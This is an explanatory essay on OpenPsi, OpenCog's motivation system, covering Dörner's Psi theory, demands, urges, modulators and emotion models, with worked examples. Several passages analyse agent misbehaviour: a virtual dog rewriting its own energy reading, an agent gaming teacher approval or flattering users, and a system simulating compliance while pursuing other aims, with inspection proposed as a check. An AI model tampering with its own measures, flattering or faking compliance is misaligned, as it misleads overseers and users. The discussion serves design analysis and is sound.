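# OpenPsi in OpenCog: how demands, modulators and rules select goals and actions

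## OpenCog, Dörner's Psi theory and the origin of OpenPsi

OpenPsi is the motivation component of OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. It selects the next action of an agent, such as a game character or a robot. Its designers adapted Psi theory, Dietrich Dörner's psychological account of how needs, emotion and thought together regulate action. An OpenPsi agent has a few internal quantities, such as energy, and must keep each one near its target. When one moves away from its target, the pressure to act increases, and stored rules supply the candidate actions.

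Since 2011, developers have used the name OpenPsi for several programs with different code and somewhat different purposes, so a claim about what OpenPsi does needs to include a date.

### OpenCog and the Atomspace

Ben Goertzel, who took a doctorate in mathematics and was trying to build self-organizing AI systems by the early 1990s, pioneered OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces OpenCog to two earlier systems. The first, Webmind, was an attempt in the late 1990s to run pattern-recognizing agents across the internet, which the technology of the time could not support. The second, the Novamente Cognition Engine, had a similar philosophy and a more structured program. The company Novamente released source code from that engine in 2008, and OpenCog grew out of the release. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) dates the founding of the OpenCog Foundation,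 which coordinates the developers, to the same year. It also lists Goertzel as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019. Developers later tried out OpenPsi on Hanson's humanoid robots, among other places.

In an early listing, *Project details for OpenCog* (2009), a developer called ferrouswheel wrote that OpenCog was meant to give researchers and programmers a common platform for building and sharing AI programs and, in the long run, to speed up the development of beneficial AGI. The software never came close to the second aim. OpenCog's developers describe their main code repository as a laboratory full of devices "in varying states of working order, from well-polished to mostly-broken". CogPrime, Goertzel's design for a whole mind, is separate from that code, and programmers have implemented only part of it, according to a note in OpenCog's *CogPrime Overview*. A description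 of OpenPsi in a design document is therefore weak evidence that any agent ever ran that way.

All the other parts of OpenCog share the Atomspace, which *The Open Cognition Project* describes as a "generalized graph store" with a query engine. A graph is a collection of items and the connections between them. Each item in the Atomspace is called an atom. Some atoms are nodes, which stand for single things such as the concept "food". Others are links, which join atoms. For example, an implication link can run from "the dog eats" to "the dog has energy". Because links are atoms too, they can join other links, so a whole rule with several conditions can be stored as one structure. The query engine finds every structure that matches a pattern, so a program can retrieve all the rules that serve a certain goal.

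An atom does not change once it exists, but the numbers attached to it do. Two kinds matter for OpenPsi. A *truth value* has a strength, which is roughly the probability that a statement holds, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence that probability is based on. Suppose a virtual dog has begged for food five times and got it four times. The rule "begging brings food" then has a strength of about 0.8 and a low confidence. After five hundred attempts and four hundred meals, the strength is still about 0.8, but the confidence is much higher.

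*Short-term importance* is a number that sets how much attention, meaning the computer's work, an atom should get at the moment. It is independent of truth. For example, the statement that fire burns is almost certain, but it can have low importance for weeks until something in the kitchen starts to smoke. An OpenCog subsystem, modeled loosely on an economy, moves importance among atoms.

Linas Vepstas, one of the main OpenCog programmers, complained in *OpenPsi review* (2016) that the chat system held almost 200,000 rules and that evaluating all of them for a single turn of conversation took 15 minutes on a cheap laptop. Nil Geisweiller, another OpenCog developer, suggested in reply that the attention system should narrow down the rules, so that OpenPsi would consider only those that currently had attention. Vepstas was working on a different remedy, a quick rule-finder that used information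 the system already had, such as the sentence it had just received.

### Psi theory and MicroPsi

Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, set out Psi theory in books published in 1999 and 2002. The theory centers on homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps certain quantities, such as body temperature, within bounds despite disturbances from its surroundings. Dörner applies this idea to the whole mind.

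The theory gives an agent a fixed set of demands. The physiological demands are for food, water and freedom from bodily damage. The social demand is for affiliation, which is satisfied by signs of acceptance from others and frustrated by rejection. The agent also has cognitive demands for competence and for the reduction of uncertainty, which distinguish Psi theory from a simple model of hunger and thirst. A well-fed agent still has a reason to explore, because exploring reduces uncertainty, and a reason to practice, because success raises its competence.

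A demand that is away from its target produces an urge, which is stronger when the gap is larger. The demands are hard-wired, but the agent learns most of its goals. It learns which situations relieved which urges, and those situations become its goals. Pleasure and distress signals strengthen these associations. Several urges usually compete, and the agent chooses among them based on the strength of each urge and the expected chance of satisfying it. Moderate thirst beside a stream can therefore take priority over severe hunger in a desert.

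Dörner then adds modulators, global settings that change how the agent perceives, thinks and acts. One of them, the selection threshold, sets how much stronger another goal must be before it replaces the current one. Without it, an agent halfway between food and water might turn back and forth until it starved. In his theory, an emotional state is a particular configuration of the modulators, together with pleasure or distress and the state of the cognitive urges, rather than the product of a separate emotion module.

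The basic unit of a plan consists of a situation, an operation and the result that the agent expects from the operation. OpenPsi's context-action-goal rules have nearly the same structure, but with a goal in place of the expected result.

Psi theory is hard to test as psychology. It has many free parameters, most of its predictions are qualitative, and the numbers it does give, such as the rate at which memories decay, are mostly engineering choices with little experimental support. Its account of emotion has somewhat better support, since researchers have fitted simulations of it to the behavior of people with different personalities. These weaknesses are acceptable in a controller for a game character, which has to produce sensible behavior but need not describe human beings accurately. They matter more when developers present the same variables as a model of human feeling.

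Joscha Bach turned the theory into a computer architecture, MicroPsi. The MicroPsi Project's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness* presents it as a description of how emotion, motivation and cognition interact in an agent situated in a world. Bach's *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (2016) dates the first version to 2003–2007 and the start of the second to 2012. The first version was used for simulated agents in virtual worlds, evolutionary simulations and robot control. Bach criticized older cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R for tending to treat cognition as problem solving in isolation, without explaining what would motivate the system to solve a problem.

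MicroPsi mainly made Dörner's theory more precise. Bach defines a drive as a demand together with an indicator of its urge, and a motive as an urge together with a goal situation. The agent selects a motive to pursue, which becomes its intention, based on the urge's relative strength, the available opportunity, the expected chance of success and the selection threshold. MicroPsi also extends how the theory represents knowledge. Dörner's networks have four basic types of link, for parts, wholes, causes and effects. Bach adds links for class membership and links from a concept to its symbol, which a system needs to use words.

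### Several programs under one name

Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller introduced OpenPsi in a 2011 conference paper. They argued that Dörner's model and OpenCog were conceptually compatible despite their very different vocabularies, and described how to implement Dörner's model in OpenCog. By then OpenPsi was controlling non-player characters in a game world, and work on humanoid robots had begun.

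Two journal papers on emotion followed. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) formalized part of the theory, borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi and ran simulations to see whether emotions would emerge from an agent's interactions with its environment. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) applied such a model to a virtual robot in a world inspired by the block-building game Minecraft. In these papers OpenPsi is a "computational model for emotion generation and function".

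By 2016, the name OpenPsi could mean something rather different. The version Vepstas reviewed that year was mainly a store of rules and a mechanism for picking one, used for a robot's movements and conversation. Its rules could cover glancing at where a person was last visible, or obeying a spoken "turn right". The discussion hardly mentions emotion and focuses on how to write rules and quickly find the ones that apply.

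In March 2018 a newcomer tried the examples that came with OpenPsi and found that two functions they relied on no longer existed. The reply in the thread *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand*, which CICS-Oleg opened (2018), was that the developers had changed the code about a month earlier and the examples still used the old interface. Vepstas added that OpenPsi was "an ongoing experiment" which had turned out to contain two separate things. The rule selector weights rules and picks one to run, while the psychological model updates demands, modulators and emotions over time. Amen Belayneh, who maintained the code, answered that the two were already in separate modules and proposed new names to end the confusion. The developers disagreed about how far the separation had gone, and they stopped maintaining the repository in 2021.

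Meanwhile Goertzel's group had moved on to Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which Goertzel and colleagues describe as a rewrite mostly from the ground up, based on similar cognitive principles. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, and OpenCog's project page lists SingularityNET, Goertzel's decentralized AI venture, as the system's developer. As of 2025 the project still supported the older Atomspace, though it had abandoned the rest of the original system. Old OpenPsi code does not run unmodified in Hyperon, so programmers have had to port or redesign it. Zewdu, in *OpenCog Hyperon*, reports a working port of the part that models demands. The page is undated, wrongly expands OpenPsi as "Open Probabilistic Syllogistic Inference", and gives no measurements of an agent's behavior.

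The redesigns change more than a port would. In 2025 Ruiting Lian and Goertzel published MetaMo, a formal framework that treats an agent's goals and modulators as one motivational state. It places two opposed goals above the ordinary ones: individuation, the pull toward staying coherent and safe, and transcendence, the pull toward exploration and change. Its stability condition requires that small differences in motivational state not grow into large differences in behavior within a few cycles. According to a Hyperon forum note, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, code for MetaMo exists.

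In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) rework OpenPsi for agents whose only environment is a conversation. They replace food and water with needs such as competence, affiliation, legitimacy and nurturing, and the available actions include asking for clarification, launching a search and staying silent. They do not present the work as a "verbatim port" of earlier OpenPsi or as a complete implemented system.

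### One pass through the loop

All these versions share a cycle, which is easiest to follow in an invented example. The example here is a virtual dog in a game world, controlled by the psychological model and the rule selector together, as the original idea requires.

The dog has demands for energy, company and certainty. It has been running about, which uses energy at every step, so its energy is now well below target, while company and certainty are close to their targets. It therefore has a strong urge for energy and weak urges for the other two.

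Next the modulators change. Arousal rises, which readies the dog for quick action. The resolution level falls, so perception and planning use less detail, which saves time but risks missing something. The selection threshold also rises, so a squirrel that causes a little uncertainty at the edge of the garden no longer distracts the dog from food.

The Atomspace holds four rules that could apply. If food is within reach, eating it serves the energy goal. If the owner is near, begging also serves the energy goal. If the owner is near and a stick is on the ground, fetching the stick serves the company goal. If an unfamiliar object is in view, sniffing it serves the certainty goal. The owner is now standing next to a stick and a strange cardboard box, and no food is in sight.

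The rule selector checks each rule's context and drops the rule for eating. It then gives each remaining rule a weight. In *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, a thread opened by ferrouswheel (2019), another developer listed what goes into the weight: whether the context holds, the rule's truth value, its short-term importance, and the urges of the goals it could satisfy. The list omits modulators, but the developer presented it as a minimum. Begging gets a much higher weight than the other rules because the urge behind it is strong and it has usually worked before. A higher weight only makes a rule more likely to run, so the hungry dog will occasionally fetch the stick instead.

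Suppose the dog begs and its owner puts down a bowl of food. The dog's energy hasn't risen, but on the next pass the context for eating holds. The dog eats, its energy rises back toward the target level, and the urge fades. Arousal and the selection threshold fall again, so the dog may turn to the squirrel.

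## Demands and urges

The virtual dog begged because its energy had fallen too low. Energy is one of its *demands*, the quantities it has to keep near a *target*. The *deviation* is the gap between a demand's current level and its target, and the *urge* is the resulting pressure to act. On a scale from 0 to 1, an energy level of 0.5 and a target of 0.8 give a deviation of 0.3. The urge grows with the deviation but need not equal it, because designers may give some demands more weight than others.

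The literature uses these words inconsistently. Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), use *Bedarf* ("demand") for the gap itself and *Bedürfnis* ("need") for the signal that a gap exists. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, rename urges "Ubergoals" because they are the agent's top-level goals. An Ubergoal is an atom whose truth value records how far the agent has satisfied it. Only its short-term importance behaves like an urge, since it records how urgent the Ubergoal is and falls to zero when the demand is within its target range.

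A goal is a state that would relieve an urge, such as standing in front of a full bowl. A Psi agent learns its goals from experience, so a new agent can have a strong urge but no goal. It then has to try different actions until one relieves the urge.

An urge exists before the agent acts, whereas a reward signal comes after an event and gives a learning system a measure of how well things went. Goertzel and colleagues compute something closer to a reward, which they call pleasure, by comparing the satisfaction of the Ubergoals with the satisfaction the agent expected. A dog that gets exactly the dinner it expected loses its urge for energy but gains no extra pleasure. A preference, unlike an urge or a reward, ranks options, and it can outlast any urge. A dog with a full stomach may still prefer chicken to biscuits.

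### What raises and lowers a demand

Dörner and colleagues built a simulated steam engine, also called Ψ, that drives around an island with 45 places. It burns oil and boils water, so both run down, and falling rocks can damage its shell. They picture each demand as a tank with a mark at the target level. This is straightforward for oil and water, but certainty, competence and affiliation are not substances, so the theory has to specify which events fill and drain their tanks.

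An event that the agent expected fills the certainty tank and a surprise drains it, whether or not the event is pleasant. Someone who predicts a thunderstorm and gets soaked, for example, still receives a certainty signal. Not knowing which goal to pursue, or how to reach it, also drains the tank. Exploring refills it only temporarily, because Ψ forgets places it hasn't visited for a long time and has to explore them again.

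Competence rises whenever the agent satisfies a need and falls a little whenever a need stays unsatisfied. It also rises whenever an action has any effect, such as wrecking a phone box, the paper's example. Affiliation rises with signs of acceptance, which the paper calls "legitimacy signals". A smile is one, and people learn others from their group, so a punk feels good at the sight of someone else's mohawk. If an agent can get these signals only by satisfying the needs of others, its demand for affiliation will produce altruistic behavior. The simulation did not test this idea, because Ψ lives alone on its island.

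For OpenCog's virtual agents, Goertzel and colleagues give a different set of examples: alertness, perceived novelty, internal novelty, reward from teachers and social stimulus. They treat hunger and thirst as optional, for designers who want to imitate an animal closely. These examples come from a design, so a particular game character may have run with other demands. Each demand is a node in the Atomspace, and program code recomputes its truth value as the agent runs. In principle, a designer can turn anything into a demand by writing code that returns a number for it.

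The table compares these demands with those of Psi theory and the 2026 design for conversational agents. The grouping is approximate. For example, alertness is hardly a bodily demand in a program.

| Design | Bodily or self-maintaining | Cognitive | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psi theory | water, energy, avoidance of damage | certainty, competence | affiliation |
| OpenCog's virtual agents, 2013 | alertness | perceived novelty, internal novelty | reward from teachers, social stimulus |
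| Conversational agents, 2026 | none | competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetic coherence | affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing |

### From a gap to an urge

For the OpenPsi of 2011 to 2013, a plain gap will serve as a reconstruction of the arithmetic:

urge = importance × (target − level), or zero if the level is at or above the target.

This follows the rule in *Das Leben von Ψ* that the strength of a need is proportional to the deviation. Mikeda and Goertzel replace the straight line with a curve:

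u = ω × φ(t − n)

Here ω is the importance of the need, t is its target and φ is a nonlinear function, for example an S-shaped one. φ is meant to make small gaps produce weak pressure and large gaps produce sharply rising pressure.

The paper calls n a "deficit", but the formula makes sense only if n is the current level. If n were already the gap, subtracting it from the target would produce a smaller urge as the need got worse. The paper's example also supports reading n as the current level. When a distressed student responds well to the agent's help, the paper counts the positive change in nurturing, affinity and competence as a success. That change is the new n minus the old n, so n must rise when a need is better met.

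The table shows this for the dog's energy, with a target of 0.8 and an importance of 1. The example curve, φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.4))), is steepest at a gap of 0.4.

| Energy level | Gap | Urge, plain gap | Urge, curve, n as level | Urge, curve, n as deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If n is the level, the dog can almost ignore slight hunger but finds severe hunger hard to ignore. The urge is about 19 times as strong at the lowest level as at the highest, compared with six times for the plain gap. If n is a deficit, a starving dog would be less interested in food than a well-fed one. It would also be calmer, since the 2026 design computes arousal from the sum of the urges. Calling n a deficit is probably a wording mistake, but a programmer who followed it would build an agent that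 behaves this way.

Neither formula accounts for how long a deviation has lasted. Under the 2026 formula, a user who has been slightly confused for an hour exerts the same pressure as one who became slightly confused a moment ago. In Dörner and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the unit that presses for action adds up the deviation signals step by step and takes the logarithm of the total. If a gap of 0.3 lasts ten steps, the total is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.1. After a hundred steps, the total is 30 and the logarithm is 3.4. A small, lasting problem can therefore eventually outweigh a larger new one, although the logarithm slows the growth of its pressure.

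Each demand has its own urge, but calculating pleasure requires combining them. Goertzel and colleagues suggest a power average: raise each satisfaction to the power p, take the mean, then take the p-th root. Suppose one Ubergoal has a satisfaction of 0.9 and another 0.1. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average, 0.5. With p = 10, it is 0.84, so the agent is fairly pleased despite the neglected goal. With p = −1, it is 0.18, so the agent has little pleasure even though the other goal is well satisfied. They remark that such choices could give systems different "personalities".

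### Regulating and maximizing

An agent that regulates a demand stops acting on it once the level is acceptable. Goertzel and colleagues use novelty as an example. When its surroundings are interesting enough, the agent puts no effort into seeking more novelty, and it starts looking only when they become monotonous. Mikeda and Goertzel likewise want to keep each need within a range, and warn against an agent that tries to "maximize nurturing forever".

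Suppose the acceptable band for nurturing runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the current level is 0.7, and one more consoling message would raise it to 0.9. A regulator has no reason to send the message and can address the user's question, whereas a maximizer would send it and then look for a way to reach 0.95.

The 2026 formula has a single target rather than a band, and an S-shaped φ gives almost no urge when the level is too high. The agent would stop adding care, but it would have little urge to back off when it was already smothering the user. One simple way to create an urge on both sides of a band is to measure the deviation from the band's nearer edge, which gives 0.1 at a level of 0.5, zero at 0.7 and 0.15 at 0.95.

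Keeping a demand within a band also limits an agent much less if the agent plans ahead than if it reacts only to present gaps. Making future deviations as small as possible is itself a maximization problem. The Ubergoals that Goertzel and colleagues offer as examples include staying alert and alive, and getting reward from the teachers, "now and in the future". A dog with a full stomach has no urge for energy today, but if its goal is to have enough energy on every future day, it can always do more, such as burying bones, guarding the bowl or keeping other dogs out of the garden.

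### Two hard cases

Suppose the dog's owner leaves the game for good. The demand for company has a target of 0.8, and its level falls to zero. If an urge is just the gap between target and level, and all demands are equally important, the urge for company is 0.8 and stays the strongest until the level of some other demand is also close to zero. The dog might wait at the gate until it was close to starving. Psi theory avoids this by also counting the chance of success, so a strong urge that is unlikely to be satisfied can lose to a weaker one.

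Every unsatisfied need also lowers the abandoned dog's competence, so it gradually loses confidence in everything it does. It hesitates and plans for longer. At the same time, its urge for competence grows, and any action with a visible effect relieves that urge. As in the phone box example, the dog may well dig up the flower beds. This is a rather convincing picture of a neglected pet, but the same design in a machine is risky because a failure in one area can produce destructive behavior in another.

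An agent could instead give up on a demand it can't satisfy. Goertzel and colleagues expect that a system with several Ubergoals may stop pursuing the difficult ones, and they want parameter settings that counteract this. Giving up is sensible when the demand is for company that will never come. But they also imagine advanced systems with Ubergoals such as promoting joy and growth, which are difficult but not hopeless. An agent can't always tell difficult demands from hopeless ones, and a tendency to give up would also lead it to satisfy its easy demands and neglect the important ones. If it refuses to give up, an unreachable target makes it a maximizer, since every increase helps and no level it can reach is enough. The restraint that regulation offers therefore depends on someone setting the targets sensibly.

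The other hard case arises if the dog can change its own energy reading. Program code sets the number on the energy node, and the dog's urge depends on that number. Suppose the dog acquires an action that writes 0.8 to the node directly. This action works every time, whereas begging works four times in five, so the rule for rewriting the node soon has the higher strength. The dog then satisfies its urge without eating, until its real energy runs out.

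Regulation helps a little, because the dog stops at 0.8 while a maximizer would write the largest number the computer could hold, but neither gets fed. Goertzel and colleagues bar immature systems from changing their Ubergoals. That doesn't solve the problem either, because the dog can falsify its energy reading without changing its energy goal. Designers have to keep the reading out of the agent's reach, which is easy when a game engine stores the dog's energy and offers no action for editing it.

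An agent can get a similar result without changing any code. It can satisfy a demand for certainty by staying where nothing unexpected happens. If it wants reward from its teachers, it may adopt the subgoal of making them smile, an example from the book, and then find that acting silly works better than learning. The less directly a number measures what the designers care about, the more ways the agent has to improve the number without achieving what they want.

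### What measures a demand in a conversation?

The 2026 design keeps competence, uncertainty reduction and affiliation from Psi theory. Mikeda and Goertzel drop the bodily demands and divide the social ones more finely. They describe two agents: CompanionAgent guides people through reflection and meditation, and ResearchAgent searches literature and runs scientific tools. Both use the same machinery, and their importance weights account for much of the difference between them. Suppose a user is both unclear and upset, creating a gap of 0.3 in uncertainty reduction and another of 0.3 in nurturing. On the curve above, each gap gives 0.27 before weighting. If CompanionAgent weights nurturing at 1 and uncertainty reduction at 0.4, its urge to comfort is 0.27 and its urge to clarify is 0.11. If ResearchAgent has the reverse weights, it asks a clarifying question first.

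The game engine stores the dog's exact energy level, but a conversation has no such number for affiliation, so the agent has to estimate it from what the user writes. The signs are ambiguous, since a user who leaves after two messages may be offended or may have got the answer. Mikeda and Goertzel leave the estimation of needs to a replaceable module and give no formula for estimating any need from a conversation. They criticize an earlier system, D2A, because its desires come from text prompts rather than lasting need deficits. Storing the numbers permanently makes an agent more consistent from one turn to the next, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

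Legitimacy is the hardest to measure, partly because the word has changed its meaning. In Psi theory, legitimacy signals serve the demand for affiliation, but in CompanionAgent, legitimacy is a separate need that stands for ethical and safety boundaries. The two can conflict, since an agent that refuses a dangerous request may lose the user's approval. An agent that measured legitimacy by approval would learn to flatter. Legitimacy also fits poorly with the idea of a target band, because it is hard to see how an agent could have too much of it. Mikeda and Goertzel concede that they have not yet formalized it adequately.

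They also worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, and they propose keeping its internal states and actions open to inspection. That would help an auditor catch a crude edit of a stored number. It would help much less if the estimate were wrong, because the log would record nurturing rising from 0.3 to 0.7 whether or not the user felt better. To check the estimate, an auditor needs evidence from outside the agent. ResearchAgent can sometimes get it by running a proof checker, which either passes or fails a proof. CompanionAgent mostly has the user's next message, and people sometimes write that they feel better to end the conversation.

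## Modulators and emotions

The *modulators*, Psi theory's global settings, determine how long the dog plans before it moves, how closely it looks at the garden, and how easily a squirrel distracts it. A strong urge for energy doesn't settle these things. Bach describes the modulators' purpose as keeping thought manageable. They limit how widely and deeply the agent searches its memory and plans ahead, because it doesn't have the resources to work everything out in full.

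### The classical modulators

*Arousal* is readiness for action, and strong urges raise it. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) calls it activation and describes it as a scale from reflection to rapid, intensive activity.

*Resolution level*, the amount of detail in perception, memory and planning, usually falls as arousal rises. A calm dog may notice that the gate is ajar and compare two routes to the kitchen, while an agitated one takes the first route it thinks of.

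The *selection threshold*, the margin that a rival goal needs to displace the current one, rises with urgency and varies between individuals. Bach associates a high threshold with a conscientious or rigid personality.

The *securing rate*, also called the sampling rate or securing threshold, is how often the agent stops to check its surroundings for changes. Here, a high value means frequent checks. Uncertainty raises it and competence lowers it, so an anxious agent checks more often than a proud one.

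Goertzel and colleagues use certainty, meaning how hard the system tries to reach definite knowledge, in place of the securing rate. The two are related, since an agent that insists on definite knowledge will check more often. But certainty is also one of Psi theory's demands, so in OpenCog's design the word can mean either a quantity that the agent keeps near a target or a setting that changes how it reasons.

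In the second volume of the book, Goertzel and colleagues propose how each modulator would work in OpenCog. Several proposals redistribute short-term importance, which the design treats as a currency. On each cycle, procedures that involve physical action or finish quickly receive extra importance in proportion to activation, so an excited agent is more likely to run them. Resolution level sets how much effort the perceptual processes devote to incoming data, and certainty sets how readily the agent accepts doubtful conclusions when reasoning.

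For certainty they give a formula. When the reasoning system compares possible answers, it can score each one by multiplying the strength of its truth value by the confidence. They suggest replacing this product with

score = strength^p × confidence^(2 − p)

where the exponent p runs from 0 to 2. Near 0 only confidence counts, near 2 only strength does, and at 1 they count equally. Suppose the dog has two ideas about where to find food. It has a hunch about the shed, with strength 0.9 and confidence 0.3, and a well-tested belief about the kitchen, with strength 0.6 and confidence 0.7.

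| Exponent p | Shed | Kitchen | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | kitchen |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | kitchen |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.39 | shed |

Goertzel and colleagues write that activation affects p but don't say whether it raises or lowers p. If activation raises p, a calm dog goes to the kitchen and an excited one runs to the shed.

The selection threshold also becomes a source of extra importance. On each cycle, the goals that had the most importance on the previous cycle receive more, in proportion to the threshold. Over one cycle, this is nearly the same as requiring a rival goal to win by a margin. If the current goal has 0.60 and receives 0.15, a rival needs more than 0.75. Over several cycles the effect can be very different, because the extra importance accumulates. A goal that received 0.15 on each of five cycles and used none of it would gain 0.75, and hardly anything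 could displace it. Goals use up importance by passing it to subgoals and by running procedures. How strongly the agent holds to its current goals therefore depends on how fast they use up importance, so a programmer can't predict it from the threshold alone.

Goertzel and colleagues describe what the modulators change but give no equation for the modulators' own values, so a programmer would have to invent a rule for how hunger raises activation, for example.

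### Six modulators for a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel specify, mostly in words, what determines each modulator's value. Their design for conversational agents calculates the modulators from the agent's current needs and urges, and also uses the agent's models of itself and of the user.

| Modulator | What it regulates | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | pleasant or unpleasant tone of thinking | balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
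| Arousal | processing speed, readiness to act | sum of the urges |
| Dominance | tendency to approach or avoid the current object of attention | expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | detail versus speed | overall urge minus urgency |
| Focus | stability of goals, confidence required before asserting something | strength of the dominant goal, and urgency |
| Exteroception | attention to the user versus reflection | ratio of needs that the agent can address externally to those it can address internally |

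Valence and dominance come from a psychological model that describes affect by pleasure, arousal and dominance. Bach had already brought this model into a version of MicroPsi for conversation. Exteroception replaces settings that direct a body's senses. Focus combines the selection threshold with the securing rate, on the grounds that checking oneself in a text dialogue differs from looking around a room.

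An agent with urges of 0.5 for nurturing, 0.3 for competence and 0.2 for uncertainty reduction has an arousal of 1.0, the sum of the three. Five urges of 0.2 each would give the same arousal, so an agent with many small urges can be as aroused as one facing a serious problem.

Resolution level is harder to compute because Mikeda and Goertzel don't define urgency. Presumably it means how soon the agent has to respond. It can't be the size of the urges, because resolution level is overall urge minus urgency and would then always be zero. With an overall urge of 1.0, an urgency of 0.2 gives a resolution level of 0.8, and an urgency of 0.9 gives 0.1. Confusingly, Mikeda and Goertzel also call the curve that turns gaps into urges the "urgency function".

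On this definition, arousal and resolution level can rise together, which is unusual in Psi theory. They do in both of the paper's worked examples, which involve a student who opens a session in distress and a user who asks for the literature on memory and sleep. This is sensible in a conversation, where an agent should respond to distress promptly but choose its words carefully. But it means that high arousal in a 2026 agent no longer indicates crude perception and hasty planning.

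Mikeda and Goertzel also give two accounts of when the modulators change. Their background section describes OpenPsi as an appraisal layer, a part that evaluates events and updates the modulators according to each event's novelty, risk, required effort and how far it helps the agent's goals. Their design instead derives the modulators from the needs before appraisal begins, a step they call "a derivation, not an appraisal". Appraisal then takes the modulators as an input.

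The order matters when an event is alarming but hasn't affected the estimate of any need. Suppose a user mentions, in an otherwise cheerful message, that they have stopped taking their heart medication. If appraisal updates the modulators, the agent recognizes the risk, its arousal and resolution level rise, and it plans its reply in that state. If the modulators are updated before appraisal, their values depend on the module that estimates needs. A cheerful message may not change those estimates, in which case the agent appraises the danger in a relaxed state, and its modulators adjust on the next turn at the earliest. The most likely explanation is that the first account describes the OpenPsi that Mikeda and Goertzel inherited and the second describes their own change to it. But they use the same symbol for appraisal in both, and a programmer who implemented both would update the modulators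 twice per turn.

### Do modulators affect only how an agent pursues its goals?

According to Mikeda and Goertzel, needs determine what the agent pursues, while modulators determine how. They consider this property of OpenPsi crucial for their purposes and complain that prompt-driven dialogue systems typically lack it.

The selection threshold is a modulator that can change which goal an agent pursues, even when its needs and available goals stay the same. Suppose the dog is fetching a stick to satisfy an urge for company of 0.60, and its urge for energy is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.15, the urge for energy would have to exceed 0.75 to displace the current goal, so the dog keeps playing. With a threshold of 0.05, it only has to exceed 0.65, so the dog goes to find food.

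Mikeda and Goertzel also make a weaker claim, that modulators "do not directly rewrite goals". This is true, since no threshold, however low, will give the dog a goal that isn't already on its list. But an agent pursues the goal it acts on, and the threshold helps to select that goal.

A better defense is that the modulators themselves come from the needs, but this would remove the distinction between what the needs determine and what the modulators determine. Focus depends on urgency and the strength of the dominant goal, so two agents with the same needs should have the same threshold. The needs would then determine both what each agent pursues and how it acts.

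It also fails on the details of the 2026 design, where the threshold depends on the needs, the self-model and the user model. The threshold also depends on the agent's previous state, because the last stage of each cycle moves the state only part of the way toward its new value. Suppose the threshold was 0.15, the needs now call for 0.05, and the agent covers 30% of the remaining distance on each cycle. After one cycle the threshold is 0.12, hunger has to exceed 0.72, and the dog keeps playing. After two cycles the threshold is 0.099, hunger has to exceed 0.699, and the dog leaves, even though its needs are the same as on the first cycle.

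Arousal can have a similar effect on actions. The design blends a fast preference, based on the most pressing need, with a slow preference, based on all the goals. Arousal and urgency give the fast preference more weight, and a need for careful thought gives it less. Suppose the fast preference is 0.8 for comforting the user and 0.2 for asking a clarifying question, while the slow preference is 0.3 for comforting and 0.7 for clarifying. If the fast preference has a weight of 0.3, comforting scores 0.45 and clarifying 0.55. If higher arousal raises that weight to 0.7, comforting scores 0.65 and clarifying 0.35. Comforting serves nurturing and clarifying serves uncertainty reduction, so the change in arousal has changed which need the agent serves. The extra arousal might come from an urge that neither action relieves.

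The example with the dog assumes that one motive controls the agent at a time, as in Psi theory. Goertzel and colleagues find this too simple for advanced systems and prefer to divide the agent's resources among several motives according to their weights. If the threshold is a bonus for the current goal, a threshold of 0.15 then gives that goal 52% of the resources and 0.05 gives it 48%, so the modulator still affects what the agent pursues, but only slightly.

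The distinction is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it cannot be relied on in every case. It is closest to true for resolution level, although a dog that looks at the garden too coarsely may miss the bowl. Predicting what an agent will pursue therefore requires inspecting its modulators as well as its goals.

### Emotion as a pattern

Psi theory treats an emotion as a configuration of more basic quantities, so a Psi agent has no variable for anger. According to Bach, the three main dimensions in Dörner's 1999 theory are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is), arousal and the selection threshold. Bach compares them with three dimensions of affect that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed in 1910. A fuller version adds resolution level, securing rate and how strongly the agent directs its behavior toward a goal.

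The table combines Bach's descriptions of several emotions. A dash marks a value that Bach leaves open.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Resolution level | Selection threshold | Securing rate | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | negative | high | low | high | low | high |
| Sadness | negative | low | high | high | low | low |
| Anxiety | negative | high | – | – | high | – |
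| Joy | positive | high | – | – | – | – |
| Bliss | positive | low | – | – | – | – |

Suppose the hungry dog finds another dog standing over its bowl. The hungry dog's arousal is high, it sees little but the bowl and the intruder, it won't give up on the food, and it doesn't check who else is in the garden. This is a fair description of an angry animal, and it explains why anger makes people both stubborn and careless.

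Goertzel and colleagues point out that nothing in the list of values that describes anger makes an angry person more likely to punch someone than to bounce up and down. A dog straining to chase a ball arguably has the same high arousal, low resolution level, high threshold and lack of caution, with only valence separating its excitement from rage. Goertzel and colleagues still think one can learn a lot about an emotion from these values, but in the second volume they conclude that a programmer who wanted an angry agent would have to add a separate rule giving it a propensity to cause harm.

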